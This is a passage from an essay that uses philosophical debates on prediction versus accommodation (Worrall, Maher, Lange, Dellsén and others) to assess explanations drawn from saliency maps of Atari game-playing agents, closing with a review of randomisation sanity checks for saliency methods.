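Mayo uses the example to find the mistake in Giere's argument. A hypothesis built from the data is certain to fit them "no matter what", but that phrase can mean two things. The procedure will produce a hypothesis that fits whatever the data are, since any five scores have an average. It does not follow that the hypothesis would fit even if it were false. If the average were not 1,200, averaging these scores could not have given that figure. The hypothesis has therefore passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed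 if it were false. To show that accommodated evidence is worthless, Giere needs to establish that the hypothesis would fit whether or not it is true, and his argument doesn't do so.

These examples refute the claim that data never support a hypothesis built from them, but they give much less support to the dawn explanation. Douglas and Magnus discuss a similar example from Hitchcock and Sober, in which a woman measures her desk at 150 centimetres and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. They call this an inference from data to a phenomenon, meaning a stable pattern or quantity behind the individual readings, and note that the width of a desk is far from being a theory. The same is true of the urn and the class average. In each case, background knowledge determines what kind of answer is possible, and only one number is unknown. We already know that the urn has some proportion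 of black tickets and that the draws are independent, so we need the draws only to estimate that proportion.

Some claims about saliency maps are like this. A researcher could measure 1,000 maps and report that the score display is, on average, twice as bright as the ball. The maps support this claim about as well as the scores support the class average, even if she thought of the comparison after seeing them. But the claim that the agent recognises dawn goes beyond summarising the maps, and nobody has a background theory that lists the representations an Enduro agent might have and leaves only one blank for the map to fill in.

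### Mill and Keynes on timing

Even if accommodation can provide strong support, prediction might provide more. William Whewell thought so, because he believed a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed in 1843. He wrote that such predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should put much weight on them.

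John Maynard Keynes (1921) tried to explain why people are tempted to think the timing itself matters. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has a reason for it from earlier knowledge. If the data then agree, both that reason and the data support the hypothesis, whereas only the data support a hypothesis that was read off them. People notice that early hypotheses are better supported and mistakenly credit the timing instead of the earlier reason. If the hypothesis was merely a guess, Keynes wrote, "the lucky fact of its preceding" the evidence adds nothing to its value.

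Bayes' theorem seems to support Keynes's view, because it contains a prior and some likelihoods but no term for when the explanation was proposed. Suppose the claim is that an agent fails on the second wall of Breakout because it relies on the score. The chance that the score display is bright on the saliency map might be 90 per cent if the claim is true and 60 per cent if it is false, since the score is useful for estimating value either way. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

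| Researcher | Probability without the map | Probability with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the two-screens argument, then sees the map | 40% | 50% |
| Guesses without a reason, then sees the map | 10% | 14% |
| Sees the map, then works out the two-screens argument | 40% | 50% |

The guesser made a genuine prediction but ends up with a much less probable claim than the researcher who saw the map first. The map multiplies the odds by 1.5 in every row, so the difference comes from the argument about the two screens, which is equally good whether someone makes it before or after seeing the map.

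The last row raises what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. A researcher who has already seen the map is certain of what it looks like. If she gives the bright score display a probability of 1, the theorem leaves her starting probability unchanged, and the map appears to support nothing. Clark Glymour considered this a serious objection to the Bayesian approach. Howson's answer was to use the probabilities she would have had if she had not known about the map, such as the 40 per cent in the table. This works in principle, but she has to estimate how plausible the argument would have seemed before she saw a picture that agrees with it, and she may well overestimate it. A researcher who wrote down her estimate before seeing the map doesn't have this problem.

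### Worrall on conditional support

Keynes explains why early hypotheses tend to be better supported overall. John Worrall's account concerns what exactly the evidence supports. He describes a scientific theory as having a core claim and some free parameters, which are details that the core leaves open. For example, the core of the wave theory of light is that light is a periodic disturbance in some medium. This doesn't determine the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so scientists have to find it by experiment.

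One way to find it is to shine the light through two narrow slits onto a screen, where it forms bright and dark bands. According to the wave theory,

spacing of the bands = wavelength × distance to the screen / distance between the slits

If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart, the screen is 1 metre away and the bands are 1.18 millimetres apart, the wavelength is about 590 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The measurement now fits a more specific theory, that light is a wave and sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometres. But any other spacing would have fitted the wave theory too, with a different wavelength. So the spacing doesn't support the core claim that light is a wave, and it supports the specific theory only if that claim has independent support. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation.

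Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory implies that a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will produce a dark band about 5.9 millimetres from the centre of the pattern. If the band is there, it supports both the specific theory and the core unconditionally, because nobody needed it to set a parameter. Evidence of any age can also support a core unconditionally if it follows more or less directly from the core. Astronomers knew for many centuries before Copernicus that planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows naturally from his idea that the earth is itself a planet, moving round the sun and periodically passing the others. The rival system, with the earth at the centre, could fit the same observation only by adding adjustable smaller circles to the planets' paths.

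The dawn explanation also divides into a core and a detail taken from the map. The core is that the agent recognises the approach of a new day and prepares for the race. It doesn't specify how the agent recognises this, and Yang and colleagues used the map to fill in "from the sky and the mountains". If the map had been bright over some other part of the screen that changes towards morning, they could have filled in that part instead. By Worrall's reasoning, the map supports the full explanation only if there is independent reason to accept the core.

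A weaker version of the explanation has independent support. The network's input is the four most recent frames, and nothing in its design carries information over from earlier ones. So when the agent switches from idling to driving, something on the screen must have changed to cause it, apart from rare random actions. Given this, the map is fair evidence that the change is in the sky or the mountains, although the importance weights of Yang and colleagues, like attention weights, don't measure effects on the output.

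The stronger claim, which includes recognition and preparation, has no such support. One alternative is that idling is a special response to the flags in a dark scene. As the sky brightened, the frame would look more like the thousands of daytime frames in which driving earned points, and the agent would go back to driving as usual. It would set off at the same moment, with the same bright patch on its saliency map, but it would not be preparing for anything.

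The score explanation is in a better position. Its central claim is that the network bases its value estimates on the score display, and if that is true, the score pixels should affect the estimate. No part of this claim has to be filled in from the map. Worrall's considered view is that what matters is whether a theorist needed the evidence to arrive at the hypothesis, not whether she actually used it. The rules of Breakout and the agents' totals lead to the score claim without any map. On this view, it doesn't matter whether Zahavy and colleagues had already seen maps with bright score displays when they proposed it. The maps give the claim about value estimates the same unconditional support in either case. That support is not enough to establish the explanation of the second-wall failure, whether the explanation came before or after the maps.

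### Order as a sign

Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivism is the view that successful prediction matters only because it tends to accompany some other merit. Worrall is a weak predictivist, even though he emphasizes how theorists use evidence. So is Harker, who treats prediction as a fallible sign of explanatory power and thinks that anyone who can judge explanatory power directly may ignore prediction. Roger White defends a strong version, in which prediction would keep some advantage even for an observer who knew all the relevant evidence. But his reason is that nobody can be fully certain how reliable the methods behind a theory are, so even he values successful prediction as evidence of something else, the reliability of those methods.

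The weak view fits the examples better. The class average is just as certain when it comes after the scores, and making a guess about the score display before seeing the map doesn't improve the guess. The order of map and explanation matters, if at all, as a sign of how the researcher arrived at the explanation and how easily a different map would have led to a different one.

This also explains the case of the scientist who fitted her theory in secret. Her lie didn't change how well her evidence supported her theory, and a colleague who knew everything she knew could assess the theory without asking which came first. But her readers can't see which hypotheses she discarded or how much she adjusted the one she kept, so they reasonably treat a successful prediction as a clue that the theory is sound, and she falsely claimed to have made one. Readers of a paper about an Atari agent are in much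 the same position. They see a few selected frames and a finished explanation, usually with no indication of which came first.

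## Why is an explanation built to fit a map usually weakly supported by it?

The order of map and explanation may matter only as a sign of some other problem, and philosophers and statisticians have proposed several candidates. A researcher who builds an explanation to fit may have picked it from a long list, fitted it to chance features of a few maps, or stretched it until it agreed with them. She may also lack a reliable way of finding explanations. All of these problems can occur with saliency maps, but some weaken the support for an explanation much more than others, and some also affect explanations stated beforehand.

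### Ten explanations and one map

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, coined that term, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for one version of the practice, in which researchers present a hypothesis based on their results as if they had held it all along. This involves some concealment, like that of the scientist who secretly fitted her theory to the evidence. Douglas and Magnus quote Gardner's opinion that lying about this would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". Yang and colleagues concealed nothing of the kind when they offered their dawn explanation. But being open about the order doesn't remove the main worry that someone who has seen the results can usually find an explanation that fits them.

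Suppose a researcher can think of ten explanations for what an agent does, each of which implies that a certain part of the screen will be bright on the map. The numbers here are invented. A true explanation fits the map 80 per cent of the time, since no mapping method is perfect. A false one fits by chance 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the researcher names a false explanation and then makes the map, the explanation passes 10 per cent of the time. If she makes the map first, and all ten explanations are false, the chance that at least one of them fits is

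1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 1 − 0.349 = 0.651

or about 65 per cent. With thirty false explanations to choose from, it would be 96 per cent.

This problem can arise even if a researcher never deliberately goes through a list of explanations. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) regret having called it "fishing", because the word suggests trying one comparison after another until something turns up, which they doubt many researchers do. More often, they think, a researcher runs a single reasonable analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. She can truthfully say that she tried nothing else, but her chance of finding something was still much higher than her one analysis suggests.

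Their example is an imaginary study that tests the theory that context matters by comparing how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test when the questions are about health care or the military. If the effect shows up only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it shows up only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher wouldn't feel that she had searched the data for a result that fit.

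People who make saliency maps have at least as much freedom. They choose whether to map the value estimate or the choice of action, whether to use gradients or blurring, which frames to show, and how bright a patch must be to count. For example, the value map of Wang and colleagues' Enduro agent was bright on the score display, so someone who thought the agent was tracking its score could print that map. Someone who thought it was avoiding collisions could print its advantage map instead.

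Gelman and Loken's argument also applies to explanations proposed before seeing the data. One of their examples is Bem's 2011 claim that students used extrasensory perception to sense where an erotic picture was about to appear on a screen. Bem replied to critics that he had taken this hypothesis from earlier research, not from exploring the data. Gelman and Loken accept his account of his motives, but they point out that the theory could also have explained worse-than-chance results on the erotic pictures, because arousal could have interfered with the students' powers. Although the hypothesis came first, it did not specify which results would count against it. "The agent relies on the score" is somewhat loose in the same way, because it doesn't specify how bright the score display should be, or in what share of frames.

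Gelman and Loken consider it completely reasonable for researchers to revise their ideas in the light of data. They also say that many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement errors are small. A patch over the ball that is bright in 10,000 consecutive frames is unlikely to be an accident of selection, but most of the published claims rest on a handful of frames.

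### Does the search make the explanation less probable?

The figure of 65 per cent suggests that a fit found by searching means very little. Deborah Mayo reaches this conclusion about a study Kish described in 1959, in which researchers compared many infant experiences, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting and adjustment to school. They found several high correlations, but with so many pairs to compare, some were likely to appear by chance. Mayo therefore holds that a correlation picked out afterwards has not passed a severe test.

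Yet Mayo allows that a hypothesis built from the data can pass a severe test, as her example of the class average shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, object that she defines severity differently in the two cases. Mayo has replied that the two definitions reflect a single idea.

In the invented example, the two definitions can give different probabilities. If this particular explanation were false, it would still have a 10 per cent chance of fitting the map, whenever the researcher thought of it. If all ten explanations were false, her way of working would have a 10 per cent chance of producing one that fits when she names it first, and a 65 per cent chance when she chooses after seeing the map. A reader who wants to know whether a certain agent tracks its air supply needs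 the probability for the particular explanation, while an editor who wants to know how many false claims a journal will receive needs the probability for the way of working.

For that reader, the map is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as probable if the explanation is true as if it is false. If the reader gave the explanation a probability of 5 per cent without the map, which is odds of 1 to 19, the map raises the odds to 8 to 19, or 30 per cent. The same is true if the researcher looks at the map first and, when several explanations fit, picks one of them at random. When all ten are false, each has about a 6.5 per cent chance of being the one she reports (a tenth of 65 per cent). If one is true and the other nine are false, she has about a 52 per cent chance of reporting the true one, which is still eight times as high. The other explanations on the list make any one less likely to be reported, but they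 do so by the same factor whether it is true or false.

The search therefore doesn't weaken the support for the explanation she ends up with, although at 30 per cent it is still probably false. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* likewise sets out when choosing hypotheses after seeing the data makes findings more reliable and when it makes them less so.

Searching among maps also weakens the evidence. Suppose the researcher has a single explanation and ten frames, and shows only a frame that fits. A true explanation will almost certainly fit at least one of them (1 − 0.2¹⁰ is more than 99.9 per cent), but a false one will do so 65 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, compared with 8 for a single frame, so an explanation that started at 5 per cent reaches only 7 per cent. This calculation assumes that the fits are independent from frame to frame.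 Real frames resemble one another, so the loss would be smaller, but a researcher with an hour of play has far more than ten to choose from. Stating the explanation in advance does not prevent this problem, because a researcher who already has an explanation knows what kind of frame to look for.

The table collects these results, together with three that depend on how the explanation is worded and how plausible it was to begin with.

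| Case (invented numbers) | Probability without the map | Chance of a fit if true | Chance of a fit if false | Probability with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation named before or after the map | 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Researcher shows the best of ten frames | 5% | over 99.9% | 65% | 7% |
| Independent argument for the explanation | 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Details filled in from the map | 0.5% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
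| Wording so loose that most maps would fit | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |

### Low starting points and loose wording

The same likelihood ratio of 8 raises a starting probability of 20 per cent to 67 per cent, but one of 0.5 per cent to only 4 per cent. Keynes had this kind of difference in mind when he said that early hypotheses tend to have reasons behind them. Colin Howson added that a hypothesis with details filled in from the data starts with a lower probability than the general one. It implies the general hypothesis but is not implied by it, so it cannot be more probable and will normally be less so.

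The dawn explanation is of this kind. Suppose that, before we see the map, there is a 5 per cent chance that the Enduro agent recognises the new day from something on the screen, and that ten parts of the screen are equally likely to be what it uses. The explanation that it uses the sky then starts with a probability of 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that the map always has exactly one bright part. If the agent uses one of the parts to recognise the day, that part is the bright one 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise one of the other nine is bright. If the agent does not recognise the day, each part is equally likely to be bright.

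When the sky turns out to be bright, the probability of the version that mentions the sky rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent. The general claim stays at exactly 5 per cent, because a map with one bright part was certain to appear whether or not the agent recognises anything. The sky version's gain comes entirely from the other nine versions. This is a numerical example of Worrall's conditional confirmation. A reader who notices only that the specific claim is now eight times as probable could easily overlook that the general claim has gained no support.

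Kerr considered a remedy like the one Howson proposed for old evidence, in which the researcher estimates how probable her hypothesis would have been without the results. He thought that people who already know the results would find it "difficult or even impossible" to do this without bias. Rubin argues in *The Costs of HARKing* (2022) that this is too pessimistic. He imagines a researcher who finds that students who ate an apple every day were in a better mood, and only afterwards discovers a theory that vitamin C improves mood and evidence that apples contain plenty of it. Because these premises don't depend on her experiment, readers can judge the argument from them first and then add the experimental result. Rubin says that hindsight may affect her private confidence, but it can't secretly affect reasons she has set out for everyone to check.

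Rubin also responds to the complaint that a clever person can derive a hypothesis to suit any result. The argument is that scientists judge how well a hypothesis explains a result, not just whether it does, and that a contrived argument will look contrived whether someone thought of it before or after seeing the result.

This is a good defence of an explanation like the one about the two identical walls in Breakout, whose premises anyone can check without a map. It is a much weaker defence of the dawn explanation, whose only "prior theory" is knowledge of how a person would play. Readers also seldom see the argument before the map, because papers print them side by side, so a reader who tries to judge the argument alone has the same difficulty that Kerr described in researchers.

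The last row of the table is the worst case. It pairs the claim that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" with a map that is bright on the counter of remaining cars. If the map had been bright on the flags that mark a completed quota, the agent could still have been celebrating. If the brightness had stayed on the road, somebody might have said that the agent was concentrating on the last few cars. The claim is too vague for us to work out how probable any of these maps would be if it were true, so we can't calculate a ratio. If most maps would have suited the claim whether or not it was true, the ratio is close to 1 and the map barely changes the claim's probability. A loosely worded claim made beforehand would get no more support than this, but a claim somebody commits to in advance is more likely to specify a bright region.

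### Fitting the accidents

Hitchcock and Sober propose instead that the problem is overfitting. Data normally contain some random error, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. If a theory fits the data better than a true one would, it has been shaped partly by the errors and will do worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when the person doing it fails to guard against this.

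They measure the risk with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model is a hypothesis with some adjustable numbers in it, such as "the points lie on a straight line", which leaves the slope and height of the line open. An unbiased estimate of how accurately the model will predict new data is

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose a model with two of them reaches a log probability of −50 on some data, and a model with eight reaches −46. The second fits better, but the scores are −52 and −54, so the first should predict better. The formula charges each model for its flexibility.

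Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator has all of it from the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think whether Penny's theory deserves more confidence depends on what an onlooker knows. If both scientists propose the same theory, or if the onlooker can calculate both theories' scores, how the theories came about gives no further reason to favor either one. If the onlooker knows neither the theories nor the methods, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to have the better score.

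That last inference is questionable because it relies on an assumption about how often people who overfit still predict well, and it isn't obvious where anyone would get that figure. A lucky overfitter and a careful scientist can both predict the second half of a data set, particularly if it closely resembles the first.

Some features of a saliency map can be the equivalent of noise, even though the same network, frame and fixed method give the same map every time. A feature may be peculiar to that frame, to the strange image that blurring creates, or to the random weights with which the agent's training began. An explanation that covers such features will not carry over to other frames or to a second agent trained in the same way.

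An explanation gains something like an adjustable number each time its author adds a clause to fit a new frame. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, had one clause for their Pong agent's paddle and another for the ball after a winning shot. Both clauses may be right. But if the map had highlighted the opponent's paddle in a third frame, they could have added a third clause to explain it, and nobody can count the clauses that could have been added the way they can count the adjustable numbers, k, in Akaike's formula.

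Counting what remains adjustable in the finished explanation would not solve this. The explanation *recognises dawn from the sky* has nothing left to adjust, so it looks as simple as possible. *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection* points out that somebody can look at the data and construct a maximally simple model that fits them very well. It argues that balancing simplicity against fit gives good results only among models that one had a positive reason to consider apart from the current data. For a saliency map, that reason could come from the rules of the game or the design of the network.

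### Fudging

The phlogiston theory held that burning substances give off something called phlogiston. When chemists established that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. This fitted the measurements but agreed with nothing else people believed about matter. Peter Lipton uses the term fudging for adjustments that make a theory fit a result but agree less well with background knowledge. He argues that accommodation, or building a theory to fit a known result, gives people an opportunity to fudge and that successful prediction doesn't, because someone who hasn't used the result had no need to adjust the theory to fit it.

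Lipton argues that people are imperfect judges of whether a theory has been fudged, especially when the theory is their own. A scientist who has just made a theory fit a result may think it is coherent when it isn't. Her colleagues can reject an absurd idea such as negative weight without asking when it was proposed, but they may miss a less obvious fudge. They can therefore take the fact that she accommodated the result as a warning.

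The dawn explanation illustrates both the objection and the reply. It evidently seemed coherent enough to publish, even though it appeals to colours that the network never receives. But a reader can find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the description of the network's input, without knowing whether the map or the explanation came first.

Other fudges are harder to see. One possible case is the claim that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. This wording lets an interpreter keep saying that the agent has concepts of divers and enemies, even though it behaved as if it didn't. Very little is known about how such networks sort objects, so it is hard to tell whether this is a fudge. Lipton's reply is stronger in a field like this than in chemistry, because there is less background knowledge to expose a bad adjustment.

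### Ninety-nine tosses

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) argues that a correct prediction is evidence about the method of the person who made it. In his thought experiment, one person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reports the apparently random results, and predicts heads on the 100th toss. Another person predicts all 100 results before any toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. The people Maher consulted gave the first person's final prediction a probability of about one half, and the second person's close to 1.

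Both people state a sequence of 100 results, and in both cases 99 tosses match it. The match doesn't show that the person who had already seen those tosses can predict them, because anyone can read back results. Someone who was only guessing in advance would get 99 tosses right with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts. Even if we had given odds of a billion to one against anybody being able to foresee coin tosses, we should now think that the person who predicted them can.

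Maher finds the same reasoning in the history of chemistry. Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 contained 62 elements, and he described three undiscovered ones that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until the first two were found and matched his descriptions. They then expected the third. Two more elements in the table can hardly explain this change of mind. Maher thinks the successful predictions convinced chemists that looking for patterns among the elements was a good method, which they had previously doubted. Historians still disagree about how much the predictions contributed to the acceptance of the table.

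Maher's argument depends on several conditions. His proof considers only methods that are either perfectly reliable or no better than chance, which he regards as a simplification. The onlooker must not already know which kind of method the second person has. If she knows that his method is perfect, or that he is guessing, his 99 correct predictions give her no further evidence about the 100th toss. The fact that someone accommodated the data must also carry no information about the outcome. This condition would fail if, for instance, an experimenter let people see the first 99 tosses only when the 100th was heads.

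The method here is to watch an agent, look at its maps, and infer what a person behaving that way would be thinking. Nobody knows how reliable this method is, so Maher's main condition is met. Suppose that one researcher in ten always arrives at true explanations this way and the others always arrive at false ones. As before, true explanations correctly predict a map 80 per cent of the time and false ones 10 per cent. After one correct prediction, the probability that a researcher is reliable is 47 per cent. After three in a row about different agents, it is 98 per cent. Explanations that she builds after seeing the maps don't raise this probability, because unreliable researchers can produce them just as easily.

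Very few people have a record of correct predictions, because researchers in this literature seldom test their explanations. A correct prediction also shows skill only if a guesser would probably have got it wrong. Agents often attend to the score, so correctly predicting that the score display will be bright in the next game's saliency map shows little skill.

Eric Barnes gives a related account that focuses on reasons rather than methods. A person who is willing to endorse a theory before the evidence comes in must have some background beliefs that favour it. If the prediction succeeds, it supports those beliefs as well as the theory, provided the beliefs were good enough to make the prediction. A researcher who predicts the map by reasoning about rewards gains support for that way of reasoning, while one who predicts it because people look at the ball gains support only for a very general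 assumption that agents look where people do.

### Claims that don't hang together

Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example. Suppose the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. Now the person who watched them and the person who predicted them seem about equally likely to be right that the 100th toss will continue the pattern. Only one of them predicted the tosses, as before, so the contrast in Maher's original case must come from something other than the difference between predicting and accommodating.

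Lange explains this with Nelson Goodman's notion of an arbitrary conjunction, a statement whose parts are unrelated, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." Evidence for one part doesn't support the other. A random-looking list of 100 coin tosses seems to be an arbitrary conjunction, so copying down the first 99 results correctly is no evidence that the list is right about the last. If somebody predicts those 99 correctly, we begin to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. When the tosses alternate between heads and tails, we can already see a connection, so predicting them adds no support. Lange thinks accommodation is suspect because it tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions.

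This separates two kinds of claim about saliency maps. If the sky is bright on the map at fifty dawns, it will very probably be bright at the fifty-first, and it makes little difference whether a researcher noticed the pattern before or after seeing the maps. Such a claim resembles the alternating tosses. The full dawn explanation claims both that the sky affects the network and that the agent is getting ready for the race. The bright sky supports the first claim, but it supports the second only if something connects the two, and the map doesn't provide that connection.

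We use background beliefs to judge whether two claims belong together, and here those beliefs can mislead us. People connect seeing the dawn with getting ready to drive so closely that the explanation hardly looks like two claims. For a network that learned only which actions earned points in which frames, the two may be completely unrelated.

### Honest data

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has made a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, while one who builds her hypothesis afterwards can fit it to the data instead. Accommodation is therefore some evidence that she did not manipulate the data.

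Dellsén's examples include Jan Hendrik Schön, who invented results for semiconductor experiments that never took place, and René Blondlot, who sincerely believed he had seen a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. More than 40 other French scientists then reported seeing the effect. In both cases, a hypothesis already existed for the data to confirm. Fraud is not very rare. In a review of surveys that Dellsén cites, 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14 per cent said they knew of colleagues who had.

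To turn doubt about data into doubt about a hypothesis, Dellsén uses a rule of Richard Jeffrey's:

P(H) = P(H | D) × P(D) + P(H | not D) × P(not D)

Here D is the statement that the data are as reported, and P(D) is the reader's confidence in that statement. In the invented example, the explanation starts with a probability of 5 per cent, which rises to 30 per cent if the map really fits and falls to about 1 per cent if it doesn't. The explanation ends up at 29 per cent if the reader is 99 per cent confident in a map that the researcher accommodated, and at 27 per cent if the reader is only 90 per cent confident in a map that she predicted.

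Dellsén says that this advantage disappears for people who gathered the data themselves, and that it may be negligible where others could very easily check the data. Anyone who has the trained network and the code can make a saliency map again, so the argument has little force when researchers release both. Few people would bother to fake a heatmap, but Dellsén counts leaving out measurements that don't fit as a form of data manipulation, and choosing frames can come close to that. A researcher who already has an explanation has a reason to choose frames that fit it, but so does one who gets her explanation from the first frame and then looks for two more to illustrate it. The argument applies only to maps that she had already made when she thought of the explanation, and only if she doesn't select among them afterwards.

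Dellsén doesn't deny that prediction has advantages such as those Maher and Lange describe, but he thinks that in most cases accommodation has some too. Since there is no obvious way to tell which are greater, he thinks scientists might as well treat the two as equal for most practical purposes. He suggests that this could be why the historian Stephen Brush found so many episodes in which scientists showed no preference for predictions. With saliency maps, it is often possible to tell which considerations matter more. In the invented example, the doubt about honesty made a difference of 2 percentage points, while having an independent argument instead of details read off the map made a difference of 63.

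## Would a network that had learned nothing give an equally good story?

In the invented example of ten explanations and one map, a false explanation had a 10 per cent chance of fitting. That chance depends on the mapping method as well as the explanation. Suppose a method brightens anything with a sharp outline. The ball in Pong will be bright whether the network tracks it, ignores it or has never been trained. If a researcher predicts a bright ball because she thinks the network tracks it, the map doesn't support her claim, because her prediction would be correct even if the network didn't track the ball.

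A less extreme case is nearly as bad. If true explanations fit 80 per cent of the time and false ones 70 per cent, a fit raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to about 6 per cent, instead of the 30 per cent it would reach if false ones fitted only 10 per cent of the time. Stating the explanation in advance doesn't help, and even a record of correct predictions becomes almost no evidence of reliability. Three correct predictions in a row raise the probability that a researcher is reliable from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent, instead of 98.

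Researchers can partly estimate the chance that a network without the claimed mechanism would give an equally good story. They do this by running the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack that mechanism, such as a network with random weights. A random network plays Pong so badly that nobody watching it would say it tracks the ball, even without seeing a saliency map. The map adds to the evidence from behaviour only if it would have looked different for a network without the claimed representation.

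Blurring leaves plain background unchanged, so a saliency map made by blurring parts of a Pong or Breakout frame can be bright only near something the game has drawn, such as the ball, a paddle, the bricks or the score. This is true even if the network's weights are random, so bright regions near objects are no evidence that the network represents objects. Training may still affect which objects are brightest.

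### Random weights, shuffled labels and an edge detector

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known tests with null models in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers rather than agents. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and replaced its learned weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output, until the whole network was random after 17 blocks. At each stage they made the map again and compared it with the original. In a separate experiment they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. They also ran the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes.

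Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels by saliency. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also used two standard measures of how similar two images look.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the score with respect to each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
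| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the previous two maps together | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each derivative by the pixel's brightness | Looks similar, but signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images | Looks similar, but signs change |

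The last two methods show that the result depends heavily on how a researcher displays and compares maps. If one pixel's score goes from +5 to −5 and another's from −3 to +3, a map of absolute values stays the same, although both effects have reversed. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. It stayed much higher when they used absolute values, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. Sundararajan and Taly had already pointed out, in a note on an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, that integrated gradients passes such a test if the signs are kept.

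Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new images. In one way they are a closer comparison for a trained agent than networks with random weights, because they have learned a great deal, but not what an observer would assume. The gradient maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. Integrated gradients preserved the digit's shape so well that Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

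Finally, they compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output looked very similar to the maps from some saliency methods, particularly guided backpropagation.

A very small network with invented numbers shows how an untrained network can produce such a map. Take a row of pixels with brightnesses

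0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1, 1, 1, 1

so that there is one edge, in the middle. Each unit looks at three neighbouring pixels, multiplies them by the random weights 0.5, −1.2 and 0.4, and adds up the results. It passes on the total if this is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is the sum over all units. In the flat parts of the row the totals are −0.06 or −0.3, so those units pass on nothing. The unit centred on the last dark pixel gets

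0.5 × 0.2 − 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.26

and is the only active one. The gradient is therefore 0.5, −1.2 and 0.4 at the three pixels around the edge and zero everywhere else. The map marks the edge perfectly, although nobody has trained the network to do anything. Adebayo and colleagues derive the general result for a single layer of this kind in two dimensions. All pixels in a uniform area have the same gradient, and pixels at an edge have a different one. They suggest that a similar principle may hold for deeper networks but don't prove it.

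These findings weaken the published claims about Atari agents less than one might expect. Almost half of the claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues rest on Jacobian maps, which in their basic form are plain gradients, and plain gradients passed the randomisation checks. Not all maps of agents pass, though. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* ran such checks on its four methods and found problems with two of them. Even when a map passes, this shows only that it depends on the network's weights, which could be true whether an agent had learned what the oxygen bar in Seaquest means or only used it as a clock.

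### Does failing the test discredit the method?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may explain some of the failures. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the image, so a random network may well respond to it, and a correct map of a trained network would also highlight it. The two maps will then look alike even if the mapping method is working properly. Similarly, the ImageNet photographs used to train Inception v3 often show a single object in the middle.

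Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the obvious object is not always the right answer. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both to 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso. Guided backpropagation did well on these tasks. Its maps of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps of a random network highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients behaved the same way, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer either method.

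Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists mainly of example maps that readers have to judge by eye, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned against relying on visual judgment. Still, one clear case is enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model, but they think a careful version of the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

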